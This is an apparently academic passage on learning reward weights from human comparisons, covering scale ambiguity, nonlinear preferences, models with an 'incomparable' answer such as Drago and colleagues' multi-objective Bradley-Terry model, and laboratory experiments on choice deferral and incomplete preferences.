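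Comparisons leave even a single reward partly undetermined, which helps explain why the weights couldn't have come from those answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what remains undetermined with unlimited data, so more questions of the same kind couldn't fill the gaps they find. They start from the idea that data can't distinguish between rewards that would produce exactly the same data.

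If a person never makes a mistake and always prefers the behaviour with the higher total reward, multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves every answer unchanged, so the scale can't be inferred from the answers. A reward function could also add a bonus when the program enters a state and subtract it when the program leaves, which is known as potential shaping. If this adds the same amount to the total for every complete behaviour, comparing complete behaviours can't reveal it.

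A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the size of a difference in reward than one who never does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often someone picks x over y depends on the size of that difference, so with enough repetitions an algorithm can infer the size from the frequency. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of clips of every length would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the task. But they stress that this relies very heavily on the exact form of noise assumed, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes.

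The scale of a reward function is arbitrary. This hardly matters when there is only one, since multiplying all its rewards by the same positive number doesn't change how a program behaves. But when two reward functions are added, the ratio between their scales affects the sum in the same way as the weights do.

A and C show how far off the result can be. They differ by seven points on speed and by seven on safety. Judges might pick A as the faster drive 95% of the time because speed is easy to see, but pick C as the safer one only 60% of the time because safety is hard to see. A Bradley-Terry model turns 95% into a reward difference of 2.9 and 60% into one of 0.4. If the reward models scale all the other gaps in proportion, adding the two rewards with equal weights is the same as putting a weight of 0.88 on speed in the original scores. A then wins easily because speed was easier to judge,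 although nobody said it was more important.

When judges never disagree, increasing the difference the reward model assigns between the drives always improves its fit to their answers. The final scale therefore depends on when training stops, or on any cap the designer puts on the outputs.

The usual remedy is normalization, which divides each reward by its spread over some sample of behaviours. This makes the scales statistically comparable, but the sample, not the user's opinion, determines the exchange rate. Across all four drives, speed and safety have almost the same spread, so equal weights on the normalized rewards correspond to a speed weight of 0.51, and B is best. If the sample contains only B and D, safety varies twice as much as speed, so normalization makes a point of speed count twice as much as a point of safety. Equal weights then correspond to a speed weight of 2/3, and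 A is best.

LEMUR outputs a set of policies, so a wrong scale harms it less than it would a method that settles on a single weighting. Rescaling one teacher's reward changes which weights correspond to which policy, and may leave parts of the range thinly covered. The danger is that a stakeholder asks for equal weights, believing this means equal importance.

An overall judgement on a conflict pair would fix the ratio between the scales. Once the user has compared A with C all things considered, the algorithm can treat the learned rewards as scores and cut the space of weights in the usual way. Answers about speed alone won't fix the ratio, however many the user gives. Answers given under weights that the question supplies won't fix it either, because whoever wrote the question chose those weights. The tests by Mu and colleagues use answers of this kind, from a scripted user (a program that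 stands in for a person) that compares segments by their true rewards.

Letting users answer "incomparable" doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Drago and colleagues prove that, in their model, even unlimited answers determine the sum of a behaviour's utilities, up to a constant, but not how strongly the objectives conflict. A user who is very sensitive to mild conflicts gives the same answers as a less sensitive user who faces severe ones.

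Assumptions about noise can also distort the weights when the algorithm has the scores. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the four answers from the user with the range of weights estimates a speed weight of 0.56 if the scores are out of ten. If the designer divides all the scores by ten without changing the formula, the model assumes the user's answers are much noisier, and the best fit is a speed weight of 1, which contradicts the user's preference for C over D. If the model also estimates the amount of noise, the answers fit best with no noise, and the weight approaches 0.53. In all three cases the cuts allow any speed weight from 3/7 to 5/8, and this interval seems a more accurate summary than any of the point estimates.

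### When overall value is not a weighted sum

The argument depends on linearity. A user might judge each drive by its worse score, perhaps because one serious failing ruins a drive. B then comes first with 6 and D second with 4, while A and C tie on 2. Preferring D to A requires a speed weight below 1/3, and preferring D to C requires one above 5/8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the feasible set is empty. The algorithm can detect this inconsistency, but it can't determine from these answers alone whether the user made a mistake or the linear model is wrong.

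Milder departures can go unnoticed. Suppose overall value is the square root of the speed score plus the square root of the safety score, so each extra point matters less than the last. B still ranks first, A and C still tie, and D still ranks last, as with equal weights. But at A, where safety is scarce, an extra point of safety is worth about twice as much as an extra point of speed, and at C the reverse is true. This user would prefer a drive scoring (9, 3) to one scoring (10, 2), which equal weights would rate as a tie. The estimated weight of 1/2 describes the trade-off between speed and safety reasonably well near B but poorly elsewhere.

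Brown and colleagues reasonably defend linear rewards by noting that the quantities in the sum can be as complicated as one likes. The designer could take square roots first and then fit weights to those, which would make all the cuts valid again. Shi and Knox make a similar argument. But someone has to know the right transformation before fitting the weights, and answers about four drives didn't show that one was needed.

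When the rule is nonlinear, a user's judgments of single drives also don't determine which policy they would choose. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) explains that a linear rule gives the same result whether one combines the objectives for each drive and then averages, or averages the scores first and then combines them. With a nonlinear rule, the two orders generally lead to different choices. A policy that produces A half the time and C half the time averages 5.5 on both objectives. Two users could give the same answers about A, B, C and D but value this policy differently. One who cares about the worse of the two averages would value it at 5.5 and prefer it to D. One who cares about the worse score on each drive would value it at 2 and prefer D.

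Comparisons between gambles could distinguish these users. Shao and colleagues propose showing people sets of outcomes with their probabilities, such as a route to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours the other time, when there is an accident. If the user compares only single behaviours and makes no errors, the algorithm gets only an ordering, and Skalse and colleagues point out that an ordering is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

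The limiting case is lexicographic priority, as with the earlier user for whom speed only broke exact ties in safety. This user ranks the drives C, B, D, A. Any speed weight below 1/3 reproduces that ranking, so the answers look linear. Then the user sees a new drive that scores 9 for speed and 3.9 for safety, and still prefers D, which scores 5 and 4. The speed weight must now be below about 0.024. Pairs with a smaller difference in safety, or a larger one in speed, can lower this limit further. The weight can't be zero, because two equally safe drives would then tie, and the user would still want the faster one. So although every finite list of drives can be fitted by some small positive speed weight, no single weight fits every list.

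## Learning when "cannot compare" is an answer

The user whose speed weights run from 0.45 to 0.60 ranks four of the six pairs of drives and declines to rank A against either B or C. An algorithm that collects these answers can discard the two refusals, count them as ties, or store them under a separate label.

### Three ways to record a refusal

Discarding is common. Bianconi, in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, points out that developers of language models throw away pairs of responses that an evaluator can't rank, even though qualities such as completeness and brevity conflict. For the drives, discarding leaves the range of speed weights found earlier, from 3/7 to 5/8. This gives the algorithm no false information, but it loses the fact that the user hesitated over two particular pairs.

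Counting the gaps as ties adds false information. If w is the weight on speed, a tie between A and B requires w = 4/7, and a tie between A and C requires w = 1/2, so no weight satisfies both. Two real ties would also make B and C equal, but this user prefers B to C.

As with the three ties considered earlier, a fitting method will settle on a compromise. A's overall score exceeds B's by 7w − 4 and exceeds C's by 14w − 7, so least squares picks the w that minimizes

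(7w − 4)² + (14w − 7)²,

which is 18/35, or about 0.51. At that weight B scores 6.0, A scores 5.6 and C scores 5.4. The program therefore selects B, although the user never chose between A and B.

Recording "cannot compare" as a tie also creates false confidence. The user declined to make the trade-off in two comparisons, but adding these as ties to the four stated preferences lowers the standard error of the Bradley-Terry estimate of the speed weight from about 0.18 to about 0.11 (by the usual approximation, which is rough for so few answers). The estimate itself moves from 0.56 to 0.53.

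A separate label avoids this, but the algorithm then needs a model of when people use the label.

### Models with room for a tie

Statisticians solved an easier version of this problem decades ago, by letting judges answer "no preference". Write δ for the difference in reward between x and y. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold η to the Bradley-Terry model, on the idea that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than η:

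P(x preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(δ − η))]

P(y preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + η)]

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two preferences:

P(x preferred) = exp(δ/2) / [exp(δ/2) + exp(−δ/2) + ν]

P(tie) = ν / [exp(δ/2) + exp(−δ/2) + ν]

A larger ν makes the judge more likely to declare a tie, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. With ν = 1 and equal weights on speed and safety, A and C tie a third of the time and B and D tie 28% of the time.

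Drago and colleagues cite recent work that built both of these models into direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. With a proper tie model, developers could keep tied pairs in the training data without the performance loss those pairs otherwise cause.

But both models use only the overall difference δ. At equal weights, δ is zero both for A and C and for two identical drives, so the chance of "no preference" is the same for both pairs. If a user keeps refusing to rank A against B, the only way to make those refusals likely is to bring the two overall scores closer together, which is the same error that least squares produced above.

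### Requirements for a model with four answers

Drago and colleagues add "incomparable" to indifference and the two possible preferences, which makes four possible answers. The algorithm has to learn a vector of utilities for each behaviour, with one utility per objective. There are no separate trade-off weights, so a user who cares a lot about safety has safety utilities that are more spread out.

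δ is now a vector with one utility difference for each objective. The user's answers are partly random, and their probabilities depend on δ. Drago and colleagues require any such model to meet three conditions. If x's advantage grows without limit on every objective, the most probable answer must be that x is better. If all the differences shrink to zero, the most probable answer must be indifference. If the differences grow without limit while some objectives favour x and others favour y, it must be incomparability.

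These are weak demands. They concern only the most probable answer, and only in extreme cases, so they leave plenty of room for mistakes.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

Fitting a model means searching for the parameters that minimize its loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the user's answers. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference in reward. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the three requirements has a loss that is convex in δ for all four answers.

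The proof uses a single family of cases, indexed by a number t that ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity. In each case, x is t points faster than y and t points less safe, so the two drives are equal at t = 0. A convex function that levels off at one end cannot increase toward that end, so one that levels off at both ends must be constant.

Incomparability must be the most probable of the four answers at both ends. Its probability there is therefore greater than a quarter, so its loss levels off at both ends, and its probability must be the same value p for every t. At t = 0, indifference must be more probable than incomparability, so p must be less than one half.

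The probability of indifference must fall to zero at both ends. If it settled at a positive value at one end, convexity would make that value its maximum. But the probability must be below p at the ends, so it would also be below p at t = 0, where it is supposed to be above p.

The two preferences therefore share a probability of 1 − p at each end. Neither may reach p, and p is less than half, so both stay positive at both ends. Their losses also level off, which makes both probabilities constant. Three of the four probabilities are now constant, so the fourth, indifference, must be constant too, and it is zero everywhere. But indifference had to be the most probable answer at t = 0, and this contradiction completes the proof.

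A refusal to compare A and C shows that the objectives conflict, but not which objective favours which drive. If one swaps the learned utilities for speed and safety, every refusal fits exactly as well as before. Halfway between these two solutions, each drive has the same utility on both objectives, so there is no conflict and the refusals fit worse than at either solution. This can't happen with a convex loss.

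Bianconi's thesis, an earlier version of this work, proposes three models that balance meeting the requirements and being easy to fit in different ways, and the later paper settles on one.

### A model that measures conflict

Drago and colleagues call it the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a strength:

- x preferred: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- y preferred: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- indifferent: α
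- incomparable: γ · √d · std(δ) + β

Here d is the number of objectives and std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences across objectives. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its strength, divided by the sum of the four exponentials. α and β describe how readily the user generally answers "indifferent" and "incomparable", and γ is the user's sensitivity to conflict.

The standard deviation detects disagreement between the objectives. It is zero if x is ahead by the same amount on every objective, and large if x is far ahead on speed and far behind on safety. With two objectives, √d · std(δ) is the gap between the two differences divided by √2.

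Suppose the utilities are the drives' scores out of ten, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.6.

| | A and B | B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in speed and safety | 3 and −4 | 1 and 2 |
| Sum of differences | −1 | 3 |
| √2 · std(δ) | 4.95 | 0.71 |
| First drive preferred | 2% | 50% |
| Second drive preferred | 7% | 2% |
| Indifferent | 11% | 30% |
| Incomparable | 80% | 17% |

The new model gives "incomparable" a probability of 99% for A and C, but only 17% for two identical drives, where "indifferent" is the most probable answer at 48%. It therefore separates two cases that a tie model can't distinguish. With only one objective, no conflict is possible, and if "incomparable" is also removed as an answer, the model reduces to Davidson's.

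However, the standard deviation measures how unequal the differences are in size, whether or not the objectives conflict. A drive that is much faster than another and equally safe dominates it, but the unequal differences still raise the strength of "incomparable". Drago and colleagues want a preference for the dominant behaviour to be more probable than incomparability in every such case. With two objectives, this holds if γ is below about 0.71. With three, γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61, because the requirement about conflicts also sets a lower limit. With four or more, no value of γ works.

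The table also seems wrong for the user with the range of weights. B and C differ by 4 and −3, the mirror image of A and B, so "incomparable" has a probability of 80% there too, yet this user prefers B to C. But the utilities needn't be speed and safety. If they are instead each drive's overall score at a speed weight of 0.45 and its overall score at 0.60, both multiplied by five, the same α, β and γ make the correct answer the most probable one for all six pairs. "Incomparable" gets 54% for A and B and 91% for A and C, and each of the four stated preferences gets at least 70%. The "objectives" that the algorithm learns can therefore be the two ends of a range of weights, and the user's refusals to compare help to locate them.

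### How far more answers help

For their bounds, Drago and colleagues assume that each utility is a weighted sum of k known features of the behaviour, such as how often a robot visits each part of a room. They measure error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the user's true answer probabilities and the fitted ones, which is zero when the two agree exactly. If the algorithm finds the lowest point of the loss after N answers, then with high probability the error is at most roughly proportional to

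d^1.5 · k / √N.

The bound also grows with the largest allowed size of the parameters and of the feature differences. Collecting four times as many answers halves it. Even if people don't follow the model, the same bound applies to how much the error exceeds that of the best model of this kind.

But because the loss isn't convex, the algorithm may stop at a local low point, from which every small step leads uphill although a better solution lies elsewhere. For that case the bound has a second term, proportional to

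γ · √(dk) · P(incomparable),

where P(incomparable) is the overall probability that the user answers "incomparable". N doesn't appear in it, so collecting more answers of the same kind does nothing to shrink it.

This is only an upper limit, and a local solution may be very good. Still, a designer who asks about fewer conflict pairs to make the term smaller gives up the most informative answers.

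With two objectives, the loss would be convex if one knew which objective favoured which behaviour in each refused pair. An algorithm can therefore go through the possible patterns of favoured behaviours, solve a convex problem for each, and keep the best solution. For a fixed number of features, the number of patterns grows only polynomially with the number of answers. But the degree of that polynomial rises with the number of features, so the method looks practical only when there are few features. For three objectives, Drago and colleagues leave finding an efficient method as an open problem.

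### What unlimited answers leave open

Drago and colleagues ask whether the algorithm could determine the utilities if it had unlimited answers and fit their probabilities perfectly. This depends on the number of objectives.

It also depends on enough variety in the questions. The pairs must include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, and two of the pairs must differ in the same proportions but by different amounts. Otherwise the algorithm can't distinguish a general readiness to refuse from refusals caused by conflict. If the features are speed and safety, the six pairs of drives meet the first condition but not the second. Adding a fifth drive that scores (5.5, 5.5) would meet the second, since it differs from A in the same proportions as C does, but by half as much.

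Given that variety, the earlier result holds, and the algorithm recovers the sum of each behaviour's utilities but not the strength of the conflict, which exists only when there is more than one objective.

With two objectives, the algorithm can't tell which is which, but this is harmless because the designer can usually recognise speed and safety by looking. The unknown strength of the conflict matters more. In the example with the two ends of the weight range, γ was 0.6 and the range ran from 0.45 to 0.60. A range from 0.375 to 0.675 with γ = 0.3 gives exactly the same probabilities for every answer to every possible question. Yet a user with the narrower range can compare B with C and C with D, while a user with the wider range can compare neither pair. So in this model, even unlimited answers determine only the middle of the range, 0.525, and not its width.

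This user has no single weight, so the middle is not the user's weight. The sum of the utilities only indicates which way the user leans when they do choose.

With three or more objectives, the algorithm may not recover the individual objectives at all. Suppose we replace each utility of every behaviour with twice that behaviour's average utility minus the old value. With two objectives this just swaps them, turning (9, 2) into (2, 9). With three, it turns (9, 2, 4) into (1, 8, 6). The answers depend only on the sums and the standard deviations of all the differences, and both stay the same, so the new utilities fit exactly as well as the old.

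Yet the original rewards and their replacement can disagree about whether one drive dominates another. If one drive is three points better than another on speed and equal on safety and comfort, it dominates. After the replacement, it is one point worse on speed and two points better on both safety and comfort, so the objectives conflict. Infinitely many other replacements are possible, because any rotation that keeps the sum fixed would work. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible answers are too few to determine the rewards for a large number of objectives. They note that stating the weights in the question, as Mu, Luan and Jia do, removes the ambiguity but requires more from the person answering.

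### From learned utilities to policies

Some of this ambiguity matters less than it seems, because the goal is usually a good policy, and any policy that maximizes the learned sum also maximizes the true sum, whatever the number of objectives. Drago and colleagues then consider what happens when a designer puts other weights on the learned utilities to trace the Pareto front.

With two objectives, every policy found this way is also optimal for some weighting of the true utilities, but the search may miss part of the front. The answers don't determine γ, so the designer has to choose it, and Drago and colleagues recommend erring on the high side. Suppose the true value is 0.6 and the designer picks 1.2. The learned conflict is then half as large, and the user's range of 0.45 to 0.60 shrinks to about 0.49 to 0.56. A is the best drive only above 4/7, or about 0.57, so if the four drives are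 the only options, the program now offers only B, although this user ranks neither A nor B above the other.

With three objectives, the possible weight vectors form a triangle with equal weights at its centre. Weights inside the largest circle that fits in the triangle, which covers about 60% of it, still lead to Pareto-optimal policies. Outside the circle the guarantee is only approximate, and some other policy could be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more than three objectives there is a central region too, but it covers a smaller share of the possible weights as objectives are added, and the paper gives no guarantee outside it.

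### A grid world with a scripted user

The paper's only experiment is a small illustration in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid for 20 steps. The agent can earn reward for reaching the bottom-right cell, for being near the top row, and for keeping away from two obstacles. It cannot be in the bottom-right cell and near the top row at the same time, so the objectives often conflict.

Drago and colleagues ran the experiment ten times. In each run, a scripted user compared 5,000 pairs of behaviours, and the algorithm estimated the reward of every cell from those comparisons. With only the target and the top row as objectives, the learned reward for the target was almost exactly right, and the reward for the top row was correct up to a constant, decreasing from top to bottom. Adding the obstacles as a third objective mixed the learned rewards. Part of the penalty for going near an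 obstacle appeared in the other two rewards, and the top-row reward gained a bonus at the target cell, as the theory of rotations predicts.

This confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about how the method would work with people. The scripted user answered according to the same model that the algorithm was fitting, and the algorithm was given the correct γ. A person would also need between four and seven hours to give 5,000 answers at the rate of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who took three to five seconds per question. Drago and colleagues leave tests with misspecified or irrational users to future work.

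### Several groups in place of one undecided user

Drago and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a group of people who disagree, with people in place of objectives and unanimity in place of dominance. If half the group prefers A to C and the other half prefers C to A, their pooled answers look much like those of one person who can't decide.

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate such groups. They work with rankings of language-model responses and assume that each ranking comes from one of k hidden groups, which may be kinds of people or criteria of judgement. Each group has its own Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer rankings. It picks the top item first, then the next from those that remain, and so on, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked early. The algorithm has to learn each group's scores and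 share of the rankings.

Their main theoretical claim, adapted from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, is that such a mixture of k groups isn't identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items. Two groups therefore require rankings of at least four items. In their example, two equal groups rank four responses, one as A, B, C, D and the other as B, A, D, C. If the groups instead ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, every ordering of a pair or triple would appear in the same proportions. The two cases differ only in whether the people who put A above B also put C above D, and only a ranking of all four responses shows this.

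That seems right, but it doesn't show that pairs are useless. The proof uses a special case in which each group gives the same score to every item except one, so it shows only that some mixtures are indistinguishable. The example also treats every ranking as if it came from a different person. If the records showed which answers came from the same person, two separate pairs would reveal the link between preferring A to B and preferring C to D.

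Li and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which each response was a list of integers and each group ranked responses by a different position in the list. When the answers compared only pairs and there were three or four groups, the algorithm did little better than guessing which group an answer came from, even after 100,000 answers. Longer rankings worked much better. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the groups often agree about a pair. If the integers are independent, even a program given every group's rule could assign only 58% of single pairs to the right group with three groups and 47% with four. But guessing gets 33% and 25%, so the algorithm also failed to learn the rules well. It is less clear whether the pairs or the fitting procedure caused this failure, because the theorem concerns one small set of items, while this test applied the same scoring rules to thousands of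 different lists.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to lengthen the rankings with extra responses written by a language model, which the algorithm places below all the responses that people ranked. They prove that long enough rankings of this general form make the mixture identifiable, but the proof relies on rankings in which the extra responses sometimes come first. The procedure never produces such rankings, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the data that the algorithm uses.

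The method did help in practice. On UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has four responses ranked on four criteria, it matched 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion. Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models matched about 27%, barely above chance. Removing the extra responses lowered the accuracy of the predicted rankings from 75.0% to 70.7%. Splitting the rankings into pairs, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered it only to 71.6%, which again suggests that pairs carry much of the information.

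The shares in a mixture and the weights in a linear scalarization are easy to confuse because both are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Suppose half the users put a weight of 0.8 on speed and the other half put 0.2 on it, so each group's share is 0.5. If the first group grows to 70% of users, the shares change but each user's weights stay the same. Treating the original half-and-half split as a speed weight of 0.5 would select drive B, which is nobody's first choice. Similarly, if a quarter of the rankings in a dataset reflect honesty, we cannot infer how much honesty any evaluator would give up for a more helpful answer.

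## Experiments in which people may decline to choose

All the models so far assume something about why a user leaves a pair of drives unranked. Psychologists and economists have studied this in the laboratory, mostly with purchases and small gambles, by giving people some way to avoid choosing. But a person who doesn't choose may be indifferent, want to save effort, or like leaving things to chance. An experiment is informative about incomparability only to the extent that it rules out these other explanations.

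### Putting off a purchase

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Standard utility theory doesn't allow this, because adding a second option can't make the first worse than buying nothing.

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested this behaviour in 1992 in *Choice under Conflict*. In one problem, people imagined a one-day sale of CD players. When only a Sony was on offer, for $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When an Aiwa was also on offer, for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% said they would wait. About 120 people answered each version. The effect also appeared with real money, in an experiment where eighty people who had earned $1.50 could swap it for a prize. When the only prize was a metal pen, 25% kept the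 money, but when they could have either that pen or a pair of plastic ones, 53% kept it. Tversky and Shafir attributed the effect to conflict, meaning that people put off a decision that requires a hard trade-off.

In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) found the same behaviour but disputed the cause. In his first study, 190 students imagined buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and a shaver, and could always decline. On average, 59% bought when they saw one attractive product, 48% when they saw two about equally attractive ones, and nearly three quarters when the second was clearly inferior. Whether the two good products differed on two features or four made hardly any difference, which is some evidence against hard trade-offs as the explanation. In a second study, 300 students, each paid $2, first looked over the same five products, so they couldn't learn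 anything about the market from the offer itself. Adding an equally attractive product still raised the share who declined from 36% to 47%.

Dhar had 30 students think aloud as they decided. Those who put off a choice between two equally attractive products were not being careless, as they voiced more thoughts than those who chose (5.2 on average against 4.2). They also said almost as much in favor of one product as the other. Dhar concludes that people put off choosing when no option is clearly better, even if the options differ only in minor ways. This seems closer to the user described earlier who has an exact weight but can't detect small differences than to the user with a range of weights.

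The purchases in these studies were imaginary, and subjects lost nothing by declining. Dhar distinguishes indifference from indecision, but his subjects had no separate answers for the two. Sudeep Bhatia offered a simpler explanation, telling Medical Xpress (2016) that the main findings on deferral can be reproduced by a model in which people put off a choice they haven't made by a certain time. Such people could have complete preferences but limited patience. Su (2023) found that the strongest predictor of deferral was the average value of the options, so some people defer because none of the options is very good. That can't explain Dhar's main result, though, since the product he added was as attractive as the first.

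### Paying to postpone

Indifference is the easiest explanation to rule out, since an indifferent person has no reason to pay to avoid choosing. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) offered people a lottery and a sure sum of money. People could commit to either one and get a slightly improved version of it, or give up the improvement and choose between the original two a week later. This turns the small-improvement argument into a paid experiment, since an indifferent person should commit to one of the improved options. Enough people chose to wait that Danan and Ziegelmeyer call preferences "significantly incomplete".

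But people might pay to wait for other reasons. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the design has to assume a link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. Someone with complete preferences may expect to feel differently about risk next week, or may just be busy today.

In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), subjects chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or let a random device choose for them. Both gambles paid the same two amounts. As the known odds improve over a series of questions, a person with complete preferences should be indifferent, and so willing to use the device, at one point at most. About half the subjects used it more than once.

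Some participants may have been hedging. A person with complete preferences who dislikes unknown odds might still prefer a coin toss between the gambles to either gamble alone. In a second experiment, Cettolin and Riedl charged a small price for using the randomizing device. Among the people who used it more than once, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl attribute the behaviour of those who were always willing to pay to a taste for randomizing. The behaviour of those who never were fits a model by the economist Truman Bewley, in which a person considers several probabilities possible and prefers one gamble only if it is better under all of them. The model has the same form as a range of weights. Cettolin and Riedl also argue that mistakes and intransitive indifference don't explain the pattern.

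If the two experiments are comparable, about a quarter of people used the random device repeatedly when it was free but wouldn't pay for it. Charging for the device doesn't rule out the possibility that people used it to avoid the effort of thinking, because someone who used it for that reason may well stop when it costs money.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, take a more general approach. They work out which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce, including hedging, and count only choices outside that set as evidence of incompleteness. Many of their subjects' choices fell outside it. They conclude that people deliberately randomize because they are indifferent, want to hedge or have incomplete preferences. The share of people who randomize is therefore a poor measure of how many have incomplete preferences.

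### Headsets, with and without a way out

An algorithm that estimates weights needs consistent answers, and forcing people to choose may make their answers less consistent. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested this with real headsets in two experiments at the University of St Andrews. They analysed the choices of 282 people, who each saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. One person in four won a headset from a randomly drawn menu. The 128 people in the forced group had to choose from every menu. The other 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now". If they won and had deferred on the drawn menu, they chose a headset from it at the end and paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second.

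Of those who could defer, 35% did so at least once, typically at about 12 of the 26 menus. In this group, 71% made no inconsistent choices, compared with 57% of the forced group. Choices are inconsistent if, for example, someone picks headset x when y is available and later picks y when x is available.

This gap of 14 percentage points is partly an artefact, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would pass the same test on the same menus. The corrected figures are 61% and 57%. In a separate experiment with gambles, permission to defer made no significant difference to consistency overall.

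A personality questionnaire gives stronger evidence. Among the third of subjects who described themselves as most indecisive, 47% were fully consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to defer. For the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. If this holds for people judging drives, an interface that doesn't let them decline would get its least consistent answers from the users whose weights are least settled.

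Subjects were charged for deferring, which rules out simple indifference, and there was no random device for those who like to randomize. In the first experiment, subjects could try the headsets before making their final choice, so they might have deferred to get more information. The second experiment removed that chance, and deferral was about as common. Menu size and position in the sequence didn't affect deferral either.

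People may also defer to avoid the effort of thinking, and this remains a problem. Because only one person in four won, deferring at every menu in the second experiment cost 12.5p on average, and it spared people from thinking about all but one menu. Eight people in the two experiments deferred at all or nearly all menus. In the first experiment, 58 of the roughly 150 people who could defer did so at least once when a menu contained only one headset, so many deferrals clearly had causes other than a difficult comparison. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 people and report that including them makes the main results statistically stronger.

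They acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences. But they find that a model of incomplete preferences, in which people choose only when one option beats all the others on the menu, fits 81% of deferrers better than the standard model does. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard model, which never predicts deferral. The incomplete-preference model also fits only 30% of deferrers perfectly.

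### A button for "I don't know"

The experiment in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) comes closest to the four-answer interface that Drago and colleagues propose. Its 639 online subjects compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Subjects compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say "I don't know how I rank" them. They also answered the same questions in a forced version, in which they had to rank one gamble higher. Everyone received $5, and one in ten received a bonus, which averaged $12.10.

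If the bonus came from the four-answer part, a program estimated the subject's preferences, predicted which gamble the subject would prefer in some other comparison, and paid out that gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti told subjects that the program would ignore any pair they marked "I don't know". Some preference-learning algorithms also discard refusals, but here the users knew this and had money at stake. The rule gave subjects a reason to answer when they were sure and skip the rest, though Nielsen and Rigotti concede that honest answers aren't optimal under every belief a subject might hold about the program.

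In this experiment, 39% of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of comparisons overall received that answer. Subjects seem to have understood how it differs from a tie. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

The options in pairs marked "I don't know" differed more in their payoffs than those in pairs marked as ties, as one would expect if conflict causes the refusals. The average distance was 6.3 against 4.7 for one reference gamble and 9.2 against 6.0 for the other. This is also evidence against treating an unranked pair as a similar pair, as *CLARIFY* does in its map of behaviours, at least when the interface offers a separate answer for ties.

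Nielsen and Rigotti then tested a prediction that follows from any set of weights or utility functions. If a person can't rank gamble p against the reference gamble, they shouldn't prefer the reference to any gamble that dominates p, or prefer any gamble that p dominates to the reference. When people gave a strict answer on these pairs, they preferred the gamble that dominates p to the reference 87% of the time, and the reference to the gamble that p dominates 78% of the time. Both rates are well above those across all strict answers, where people preferred the other gamble about 62% of the time and the reference about 38%.

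The gaps in subjects' preferences seem to come mainly from unsettled attitudes to risk, rather than from uncertainty about the dictionary. Of the subjects who felt certain of the chance of a verb, 36% still said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who felt uncertain. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave about 300 new subjects the exact probability, the share was 37%. This supports the analogy with drives, where the scores may be known but the exchange rate between them is missing.

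The experiment used no random device, so a taste for randomizing can't explain the answers. Laziness is harder to rule out. "I don't know" was the slowest answer, at 10.5 seconds against 8.8 for a strict preference, which doesn't look like laziness, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The longer time would also fit Bhatia's account, in which people give up after trying for a while.

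In another treatment, Nielsen and Rigotti showed 200 people pairs with some of the payoffs hidden behind symbols and sums. About half said they couldn't rank the two most complicated pairs, and 76% gave that answer at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people say they don't know when they really don't, which seems fair. But missing information and awkward arithmetic then lead to the same answer as an unsettled trade-off.

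They also raise the possibility that nearly everyone has gaps in their preferences. When subjects had stated a strict preference in the four-answer version, they chose the other gamble in the forced version 14% of the time. If each reversal counts as hidden incompleteness, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences. This figure is weak evidence, because someone who slipped at random on 14% of questions would almost certainly reverse at least one of the 45 or so strict answers that a typical subject gave. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people marked "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8, but both responses could occur because the two gambles were almost equally attractive. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and that researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete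 preferences.

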